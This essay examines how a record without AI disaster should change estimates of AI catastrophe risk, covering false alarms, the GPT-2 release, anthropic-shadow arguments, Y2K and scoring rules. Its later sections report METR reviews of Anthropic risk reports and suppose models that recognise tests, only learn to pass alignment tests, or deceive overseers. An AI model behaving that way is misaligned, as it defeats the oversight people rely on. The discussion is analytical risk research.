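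With AI, the doses are amounts of computing power. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, argued that safety advocates had panicked about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, and now 10²⁵. Alexander casts these opponents as the patient. But it isn't clear that anyone had made the forecasts they were mocking. A person can ask for a model to be tested while thinking it is very probably harmless. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, a reader asked for a link to one falsified prediction of AI danger. The critic who had been arguing from such predictions replied that they had assumed some existed but had no idea where to find any.

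### Where the doctor's defence runs out

This reply would excuse any alarmist if used carelessly. Alexander tests it on an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. They win, the next election takes place as usual, and Penny says it again. Alexander thinks listeners should stop believing her, because the risk she describes doesn't grow as the risk from a drug does. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and the chance of harm rises with the dose, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election or certain in the end. A sensible listener assigns the same chance of dictatorship to each term and changes it only on new evidence.

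Suppose the listener puts that chance at 0.00001 per cent, Penny puts it at 90 per cent, and the listener thinks the two views equally likely to be right. Averaging them gives an estimate of 45 per cent. If Penny is right, the chance of three uneventful terms is one in a thousand, so after them the listener's estimate should drop to 0.09 per cent.

Alexander groups AI with the drug because AI's power will keep growing. But a catastrophe also requires a person or system to use that power destructively and everyone else to fail to stop it. One reader of the essay argued that many defenders with 10²⁶-operation systems could probably stop an attacker with a 10²⁷-operation one, if they had practised on weaker attackers. Another replied that a tenfold difference might be like the gap between monkeys and people, and that the defenders' systems could be unreliable or busy fighting one another. Neither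 had much evidence, but whether defenders could stop such an attacker bears more directly on the risk of catastrophe than the number of past warnings does.

How long the doctor's defence lasts depends on the probability someone initially gives to "never". A third reader imagined guessing a number between 1 and 100, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the true number is above 100. If the guesser has reached 99 and the answer is still "higher", there is a 91 per cent chance that the number is 100 and a 9 per cent chance that it is above 100. If the guesser had started with a 20 per cent chance that it was above 100, that chance would now be 96 per cent.

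A 0.1 per cent chance that a drug has no fatal dose is generous, since even water is toxic in large enough amounts. Many people would start with a chance well above 20 per cent that AI never causes extinction, however capable it becomes. The drug analogy therefore only partly fits AI. AI's capacity for harm does grow, and a false alarm about a weak system is little evidence about a much stronger one. But each safe step should also make people less sure that a fatal level exists, and faster than the doctor's story suggests.

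### Counting past fears

A single false alarm, such as the one about coffee, adds almost no evidence, because everyone already knew that people sometimes worry needlessly. In an Astral Codex Ten essay about the coffee comparison, Alexander counters it with tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. He finds the same weakness in an argument for worrying about AI. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns about the technology, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to make one. Alexander had liked this story, but it shows only that one confident denial was wrong.

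A rate would be more useful than an anecdote. To calculate one, someone would have to list past technologies without regard to how they turned out, then record which ones drew warnings and which did serious harm. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People warned | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Nobody warned | 2 | 158 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

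Here serious harm followed 20 per cent of the 40 warnings but occurred in only 5 per cent of all cases, so hearing a warning should quadruple a listener's estimate of the risk. A sceptic could still truthfully say that warnings usually fail, since the other 32 were false alarms, a rate of 80 per cent. If people had warned at random, about 38 of the 40 warnings, or 95 per cent, would have been false. The 80 per cent rate is informative only when compared with that 95 per cent, which can't be calculated without counting the technologies that nobody warned about. Coffee belongs in the top right of such a table (a warning but no serious harm) and tobacco roughly in the bottom left (serious harm but no warning), but neither side has counted the other cases.

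Anyone calculating a false-alarm rate would also have to decide what counts as a warning coming true. The blogger algon33 argues that many of the alarmists people now laugh at were right about the particular harm they named. Machines put textile workers out of work, books made memorising less common, and coffee houses became breeding grounds for revolution. In algon33's view, the alarmists were wrong about the overall result, because the benefits were larger than the harms. The false-alarm rate would be much lower if a warning counted as true when the named harm occurred than if it counted only when society was ruined.

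But algon33 picked these examples by hand, as the sceptics pick theirs, so the examples can't show what share of alarmists were right. Nobody seems to have gathered an unbiased sample. Alexander says that showing needless panics outnumber ignored dangers is "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

Claims of AI catastrophe are closer to forecasts of general ruin than to forecasts of lost weaving jobs, so a narrower reference class fits them better. Ben Landau-Taylor describes one in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which argues that modern societies since the First World War have kept producing popular predictions that technology is about to destroy civilisation. The predictions before AI were about aerial bombing, nuclear blast, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

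Landau-Taylor finds a similar pattern each time. Intellectuals argue, often soundly, that some extreme version of a trend would be fatal. A few of them then use far weaker assumptions to describe how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. The public loses interest after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks people who fear AI are making the same unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "soon".

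The failure of eight predicted apocalypses to happen is weaker evidence against such predictions than it seems. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of coming true, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that none would happen. If the eight cases are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate at which such predictions come true is 31 per cent. Counting the three nuclear fears as one case raises the limit to 39 per cent.

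Some of the eight are not really failures, either. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has taken place. Landau-Taylor has better evidence against the forecast than the passing of time, because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere much faster than the models predicted. The alarm about pollution may have been right about what would have happened if rich countries had not forced industry to clean up in the 1970s.

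Landau-Taylor concedes that the destructive power of technology is growing, that we are surely closer to catastrophe than in 1918, and that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. The list of false alarms is still a good reason to distrust a forecaster who has a strong argument that a catastrophe is possible but only a feeling that it will happen soon.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

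GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, is often cited as a false alarm about AI itself. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was holding back the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications". The phrase "too dangerous to release", commonly attributed to OpenAI, as in The Decoder's account, does not appear there. OpenAI said people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It gave no probability or date, and predicted nothing resembling mass death or loss of control.

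OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version of 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), followed by 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The gaps between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on the process.

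When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

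In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 release as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan it, replied that releasing the model in stages and sharing the lessons was sound practice. He also feared a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

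Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, criticized it more strongly in 2024. Clark wrote in the newsletter *Import AI* that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use had probably been mass-producing low-quality text for money, which was not on the list. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) had already acknowledged that misuse often differed from what the company feared most.

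Clark also regretted that some of the warnings, such as the one about impersonation, lacked experiments to support them. EFF, a digital-rights group, had criticised OpenAI in 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark suspected that the caution had backfired by provoking other developers to build and publish similar models.

GPT-2 therefore fits algon33's pattern, in which alarmists name the right harms but misjudge their size. The case is weak evidence against catastrophe claims, because OpenAI had not made one, but it gives a stronger reason to doubt developers' sense of timing. Clark concluded that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how severe they will be.

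### What a failed warning should cost the warner

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the public should have learned its lesson by now. Several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, and in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses them of repeating the same pattern for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He is questioning their motives, since a company that gains publicity from warnings may issue them whether or not the danger is real. If it does, its warnings have a likelihood ratio near 1, like the random ones in the invented table, and deserve little weight even before any of them proves false.

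A record of false alarms counts only against claims that people must take on the company's word. The Decoder noted that when Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it had evidence that OpenAI had lacked in 2019, namely thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. A software maker can check a reported flaw without trusting whoever reported it.

When a warning rests on the warner's judgement, its failure should lower trust in proportion to the confidence stated. If the rival view is that there is practically no risk, a failed warning cuts the odds that the warner is right by 2 per cent if the warner put the risk at 2 per cent, and by 90 per cent if the warner put it at 90 per cent. After three such failures, the first warner keeps 94 per cent of the original odds and the second keeps a thousandth.

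OpenAI gave no figure in 2019, so readers have to supply their own. Someone who took the announcement to mean a 10 per cent chance of serious misuse within the year should have cut the odds that the warning was sound by a tenth when the year passed without any. Someone who took it to mean 80 per cent should have cut them by four-fifths. People who warn without giving numbers make this correction hard to apply, which is a good reason to give their warnings less weight from the start.

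A danger does not shrink because the person warning of it has lost all credibility. In one of Alexander's examples, a pundit wrongly predicts that the ageing Cuban leader Fidel Castro is about to die. Listeners should then ignore the pundit and go back to the actuarial table, which gives the chance of dying at each age, a chance that rises every year for a man as old as Castro.

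## Why a record without disaster can mislead

The update formula calculates how much a quiet period should lower a probability, but it doesn't account for why the period was quiet. Observers might see a past decade without an AI catastrophe because only survivors can look back, because people acted on the warnings, because AI systems could not yet do the damage, or because there was never much danger. These explanations have very different implications for the next decade.

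### Looking back from a surviving world

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have wiped them out, because nobody can find such a disaster in their own past. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories with no one to observe them. ("Anthropic" comes from the Greek for "human being" and doesn't refer to the company.)

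One example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which about 74,000 years ago may have cut the human population to about 1,000. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 Earths, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 Earths without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 Earths with survivors, or 9 per cent, would therefore have an eruption in their past. A geologist who took 9 per cent as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

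The deadlier the event, the larger the error. If only 1 per cent of the worlds it strikes survive, the estimate is off by a factor of about 50. If none do, every surviving world has a clean record, however dangerous the volcano is. Ćirković and colleagues therefore wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. They used this against a well-known argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe. Hut and Rees had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, at energies above those of any collider, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues did not find this reassuring, since nobody could have observed anything else.

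The anthropic shadow only arises with disasters that can leave no one alive to observe them, and it is small if most worlds survive. Suppose 500 of 1,000 worlds have an eruption and 99 per cent of those 500 survive. Then 495 of the 995 inhabited worlds have an eruption in their past, which is almost the true rate of one in two. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100 million people would leave billions to record it, and most ways of losing control of AI would leave people who noticed. So the anthropic shadow can't explain why neither has happened.

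### Survival as ordinary evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) thinks the shadow makes no difference even for extinction. Thomas accepts the 9 per cent figure but says it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it. Although survivors on very dangerous Earths will tend to find few eruptions, such Earths rarely have survivors.

Suppose a geologist finds one eruption in eleven periods and wonders whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The table starts with 100,000 Earths for each chance. As before, one in ten of the Earths hit by an eruption survives it.

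| Chance of an eruption per period | Earths at the start | Inhabited after 11 periods | Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100,000 | 139 | 54 |
| 1 in 11 | 100,000 | 39,103 | 3,855 |

Among inhabited worlds, 39 per cent of the dangerous kind have a single past eruption, against 10 per cent of the safer kind. Ćirković and colleagues had noticed this difference, which taken alone favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But survival itself favours the lower rate, 1 in 11, by 281 to 1. With both facts included, the geologist's evidence favours 1 in 11, the rate first estimated from the rocks, by 72 to 1. Thomas calls leaving out survival a form of base-rate neglect, which means attending to a new clue while forgetting how common each possibility was beforehand.

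A defender of the anthropic shadow can still object that the geologist was bound to find a surviving world. Thomas answers with two characters, Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth from Mars, where volcanoes pose no threat. Jill could have found Earth lifeless, so its survival is clearly evidence for her that the risk is low. If Jack and Jill then share everything they know about both planets, the only remaining difference is which of them is Jack and which is Jill. That has no bearing on volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk.

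Ordinary survivorship bias depends on how a researcher picks the sample. If she looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, she will find them even if the diet is bad for the heart. But if she picks ten young people on the diet at random and all ten reach 100, their survival is evidence about the diet's effects. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is not necessarily like the first sample just because the people studying it are survivors.

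This can make a large difference when the record is long. Thomas discusses a 2019 study of natural extinction risks by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. The study also tried to correct for the time a species needs before it can examine its own past. If that time were the full 200,000 years, the correction would remove this evidence for the lower risk entirely. Thomas argues that the evidence keeps its full strength, because people discovered how long their species has lasted and can use that discovery like any other.

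Thomas admits that the argument depends on whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after taking into account who they are, and philosophers disagree about this. Still, defenders of the shadow have to explain why moving from Mars to Earth should change an estimate about Earth's volcanoes, and that looks hard to do.

For most AI forecasts, it makes little difference whether survival counts as evidence. For a 10 per cent forecast spread evenly over the decade, like the low end of Hubinger's, one year without extinction multiplies the forecast's odds against a no-risk view by 0.99 if survival counts and by 1 if it doesn't. The difference becomes large only for someone who had predicted extinction with high confidence. Nine years without extinction cut the odds of the 90 per cent view to about a fifth if survival counts, but a forecaster who believed the strongest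 version of the shadow would leave those odds unchanged, conveniently protecting the forecast from the evidence against it.

### When people act on the warning

Acting on a warning can also prevent the predicted disaster, which can make the warning look wrong. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might take "00" to mean 1900. In the 1990s, many of them warned that payrolls, banks and power grids could fail when 1999 ended. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing software. Only scattered faults occurred, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none would have happened anyway.

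The Y2K computer fault was real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. Some of the faults that programmers missed did serious harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages after the date change and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

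Italy and Russia started their Y2K repairs late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet they had only slightly more trouble. If the repairs had been preventing a disaster, it should have struck there. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in 2005 that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected. The comparison is imperfect because late starters could buy software that American suppliers had already repaired, and some had fewer computers in critical places. There was also no controlled comparison of similar banks with and without repairs. The evidence best fits the view that many central systems needed the work and much of the checking elsewhere was wasted.

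The quiet New Year could not settle this by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of widespread blackouts if the power companies did nothing and 2 per cent if they repaired their systems. The companies make the repairs, and there are no widespread blackouts. The forecaster gave that outcome a 98 per cent chance, and a sceptic would have given it about 100 per cent, so it multiplies the odds that the forecaster is right rather than the sceptic by only about 0.98. If the companies had done nothing, the same outcome would have multiplied those odds by about 0.4.

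The repairs count in the forecaster's favour only if the forecaster gave both figures beforehand. Someone who announces only "60 per cent" and mentions the repairs in January is asking to replace a factor of 0.4 with one of 0.98 after seeing the result. A forecaster who can do this every time loses almost no credibility. The repairs may be a good explanation, but listeners cannot tell it from an excuse.

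AI forecasts vary in how well they meet this standard. Jurkovic's coin-toss estimate applies only without a substantial, deliberate slowdown, which outsiders could at least try to check. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also attaches a condition to Hubinger's estimate, that the danger comes "without proper safeguards". This condition is much harder to use because, if no catastrophe has happened by 2036, people could still disagree about whether the safeguards were proper. A usable version would name the safeguards and the date by which companies must have them, and give a second probability for the case where they do.

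Some AI developers have already acted on warnings. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not intended. If the coming year is quiet, these slowdowns may be part of the reason. But they would be less durable than the year 2000 repairs of the 1990s. A program that handles the year 2000 correctly will keep doing so, whereas developers have to make each new AI model safe, and they may put less effort into it after several years in which nothing went wrong.

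### When systems can't yet do the harm

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk assessment of its own models, and judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training.

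The reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

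Jurkovic, the first of the three reviewers, also made the coin-toss forecast for 2030. The review and the forecast are consistent. If the models of July 2026 were safe mostly because they were not capable enough to be dangerous, their good record gives little reassurance about the models of 2029.

METR had relied partly on the same reason a year before, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk, in part because of what they couldn't do. Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). No catastrophe happened between the two ratings, so someone watching only for catastrophes would have seen no change.

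The margin may be shrinking in other areas too. Anthropic also assesses the danger that AI will take over much of the research that produces better AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

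As part of the case for low risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims in its contents list that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, experience with the earlier models will be a poor guide when people most need one.

### Four ways for humanity to survive

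*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes what would have to go right for the record to remain without disaster for a few thousand years. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

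In a technical plateau, the science turns out to be too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Its present limits would then be permanent, and disaster would stay absent whatever people did. AI's rapid improvement so far, and the money and talent that developers are putting into it, count against this. Cappelen and colleagues add that systems would not need to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. Millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons might be enough.

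A cultural plateau, in which people ban the dangerous research, is less likely when no disaster has happened. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "Right now, we don't have an emergency", and without one it's hard to see governments agreeing to give up something so profitable. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents tend to change few minds, and ones large enough to change many are much less likely. So a society that waits for proof before it bans anything would need an accident bad enough to persuade people but not so bad that it is itself the catastrophe.

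In the alignment story, powerful systems have no reason to destroy humanity. They could merely be indifferent to people. But even systems with harmless goals could compete with people for energy and computing power, or resist people's attempts to control them. And if an indifferent system went away and left people alone, companies would build another that was more useful to them.

In the oversight scenario, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people detect and disable them every time. The record contains no disaster even though the danger is large. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could keep stopping such systems for thousands of years, because safety methods and dangerous capabilities won't improve at the same pace, and one period in which safety falls behind could be enough for a disaster. Success also creates a problem, because as long as nothing goes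 wrong, researchers have every reason to build more powerful systems.

The paper treats the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 to the power of 4, or about 6 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the figure falls to 0.16 per cent. But the holes can line up, because a system good enough at deception to get through alignment training would probably be good at fooling its overseers too. If oversight worked only 10 per cent of the time in such cases, and the other layers still worked 50 per cent of the time, the chance that all four fail would rise from about 6 per cent to about 11 per cent.

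METR's finding makes it hard to estimate these probabilities from the record so far. If the July models were safe mainly because their abilities were limited, their good behaviour is little evidence about whether alignment or oversight would hold for stronger models. Someone who thinks each of those layers is 80 per cent reliable needs other evidence for that figure.

### If there was never much danger

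The remaining possible explanation, and the simplest, is that AI does not cause catastrophes or does so very rarely. This would explain every year without a disaster on its own, so it deserves substantial weight.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that talk of destruction always sounds speculative, and that asking how humanity survives shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, since each survival story also contains guesses. This is a useful exercise for a sceptic who has never asked which story they believe. But it starts from a premise that the sceptic may reject, that very powerful AI would destroy humanity unless something stopped it. People don't ask how humanity will survive a technology until they have some reason to think it could kill everyone. The exercise doesn't provide that reason, though it can show what a sceptic needs to believe once there is one.

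We can't tell from a clean record whether a danger is small or absent, just as we couldn't from the billion harmless conversations. The difference could matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety.

### Telling the explanations apart

More years without disaster under the same conditions would help very little in choosing among the four explanations, because such years are consistent with all of them. The explanations differ on what would happen when conditions change.

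| Explanation for the quiet | What to expect as AI improves | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Only survivors can look back | The record stays a poor guide to extinction, but not to smaller disasters | Many disasters with witnesses, and a gap only where nobody would be left |
| People heeded the warnings | Quiet for as long as the precautions keep up | More trouble where developers skip or relax the precautions |
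| Systems can't yet do it | Trouble grows as systems become more capable | Systems that attempt harm and fail for lack of skill |
| There is little danger | Quiet, even with fewer precautions | Capable systems with real opportunities that cause no serious harm |

Several of these explanations can be true together, and METR's reviewers gave some weight to more than one, but their predictions differ. Near misses should become more serious with each generation of models if limited capability explains most of the record, but not if the danger is small. A few generations of very capable systems with wide access and no serious harm would be much better evidence for the sceptics than the whole record up to 2026.

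Researchers can test for some of this without waiting. They can give a model a chance to do harm inside a sealed-off computer, with the usual safeguards removed, and see whether it tries. If it tries and fails, its capabilities are probably limited. If it could succeed but doesn't try, that is evidence that it is aligned or that the danger is small. But a model may recognise the test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment. Cotra has a similar worry about the standard alignment tests that companies report, because it's hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

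Accidental lapses can be informative too. According to the security blogger's summary, Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the chemical and biological weapons coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. If nobody used the models to build such a weapon in those months, the missing protection can't be what prevented it. This is only weak evidence that the danger is small, since few people try to build such weapons in any given year and other safeguards may have been working.

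Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together.

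## Scoring forecasts of events that have not occurred

No single outcome can prove a forecast of 20 per cent right or wrong. Researchers grade such forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

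Write *p* for the stated probability, and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common penalties are:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. If someone gives rain a 70 per cent chance and it rains, their Brier score is 0.09 and their logarithmic score is 0.36.

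Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and says *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, someone who believes an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.20 for saying zero.

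The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. The penalty can be capped, for instance by treating every probability below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000. However, *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, includes a proof that this cap makes the rule improper. Forecasters who think an event very unlikely can expect a lower penalty if they misreport their belief. For example, one who believes the probability is 0.12 per cent expects a penalty of 0.0093 for reporting that figure and 0.0083 for reporting zero.

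### One quiet century

The 0.12 per cent figure was the median forecast of a sceptical group when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median in a worried group was 20 per cent. The table shows the scores for both forecasts.

| By 2100 | Brier, 20% forecast | Brier, 0.12% forecast | Log, 20% forecast | Log, 0.12% forecast | Odds of the 20% view against the 0.12% view, multiplied by |
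|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.04 | 0.0000014 | 0.223 | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Catastrophe | 0.64 | 0.998 | 1.61 | 6.73 | 167 |

The likelihood ratio, not the ratio of Brier scores, measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another. If the event does not occur this century, the worried group's Brier penalty will be nearly 28,000 times the sceptics'. But the worried group gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 and the sceptics gave it 0.9988, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.9988, or about 0.80. An onlooker who began at even odds would end the century still giving the worried view a 44 per cent chance of being the better one.

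A catastrophe would multiply the odds by 0.2 / 0.0012, or 167, and take the same onlooker, if still alive, to 99.4 per cent. Both ratios can be calculated from the logarithmic scores, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. The difference between their Brier scores does not correspond to the likelihood ratio in this way.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules may rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent. On average, the Brier score would favour the sceptics, because their estimate of 0.12 per cent is closer to 5 than the worried group's 20 per cent is. The logarithmic score would favour the worried group, because their estimate is four times too high while the sceptics' is about forty times too low. The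 rules disagree whenever the true chance is between roughly 4 and 10 per cent, which is a problem because many people's estimates fall in that range.

If an event happens one time in ten, the Brier score on average rates a forecast of zero above a forecast of 25 per cent, even though the zero is refuted every time the event occurs. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks meteorologists should abandon the score for this reason. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a true chance below one half, the Brier score on average prefers zero to every forecast more than twice the true chance. They think the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used, and they lean towards the logarithmic score where a missed alarm could lead to deaths, as seems to be the case for catastrophe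 forecasts.

### How many questions it would take

A forecast about a whole century provides only one question to score. With many similar questions, even small differences between forecasters would show. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 1 per cent chance and another gives 0.1 per cent. Each time an event does not occur, the odds in favour of the second forecaster grow by a factor of 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. After 300 questions with no events, the likelihood ratio is about 15, which is decent evidence. If one of the 300 events had occurred, the ratio would be about 1.5.

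The 300 have to be independent, though. Asking whether AI will cause extinction by 2040, by 2041 and so on produces many questions but hardly more evidence than asking once.

Earthquake researchers have many separate cases, but they still have difficulty scoring forecasts of rare events. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.1 per cent with one a third as large for each of 10,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude. The higher forecast implies about ten earthquakes and the lower about three. Their test favours the higher forecast only if at least 13 earthquakes occur, and the lower only if at most one does. The result is inconclusive for any number from two to 12.

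The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that far more questions would be needed. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. For the first to have a 95 per cent chance of the better record, each would have to answer roughly a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

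This claim is too strong. The two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides a small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference under the logarithmic score. The forecasters would disagree only on the 1,000 or so with a true chance below 1 per cent. The habit is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has even 1,000 independent questions about rare AI disasters.

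### Whether the number means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is partly about measuring skill, but mainly about legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an expert's estimate of 10 per cent isn't one unless somebody can explain the figure. They see three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability, and they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

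Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inductive forecasting, which counts similar past cases, fails here because there is no suitable reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but the two reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate comes from a model that both parties trust. Asteroids are a rare extinction risk for which this works, although the estimate also relies on counting impacts. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to unseen large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. In the nearest equivalent for AI, forecasters assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, then guess how much that is. Even a good guess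 would provide no information about loss of control.

That leaves subjective probability, which relies on the forecaster's judgement instead of an explanation. People might accept this from someone with a good record, but if a brilliant forecaster of elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few would start preparing, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious connection with predicting alien landings.

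Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate the estimates. Because the logarithmic score penalizes a missed disaster so heavily, they think an unsure forecaster will pick the high end of the range. But a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean rather than the high end, as they concede in a footnote. Someone who finds 0.01, 0.1 and 10 per cent equally plausible should answer 3.4 per cent, which is 34 times the middle figure and comes almost entirely from the 10 per cent estimate. That answer honestly reflects the forecaster's beliefs, and it shows how much a headline number can depend on one scenario the forecaster can't rule out.

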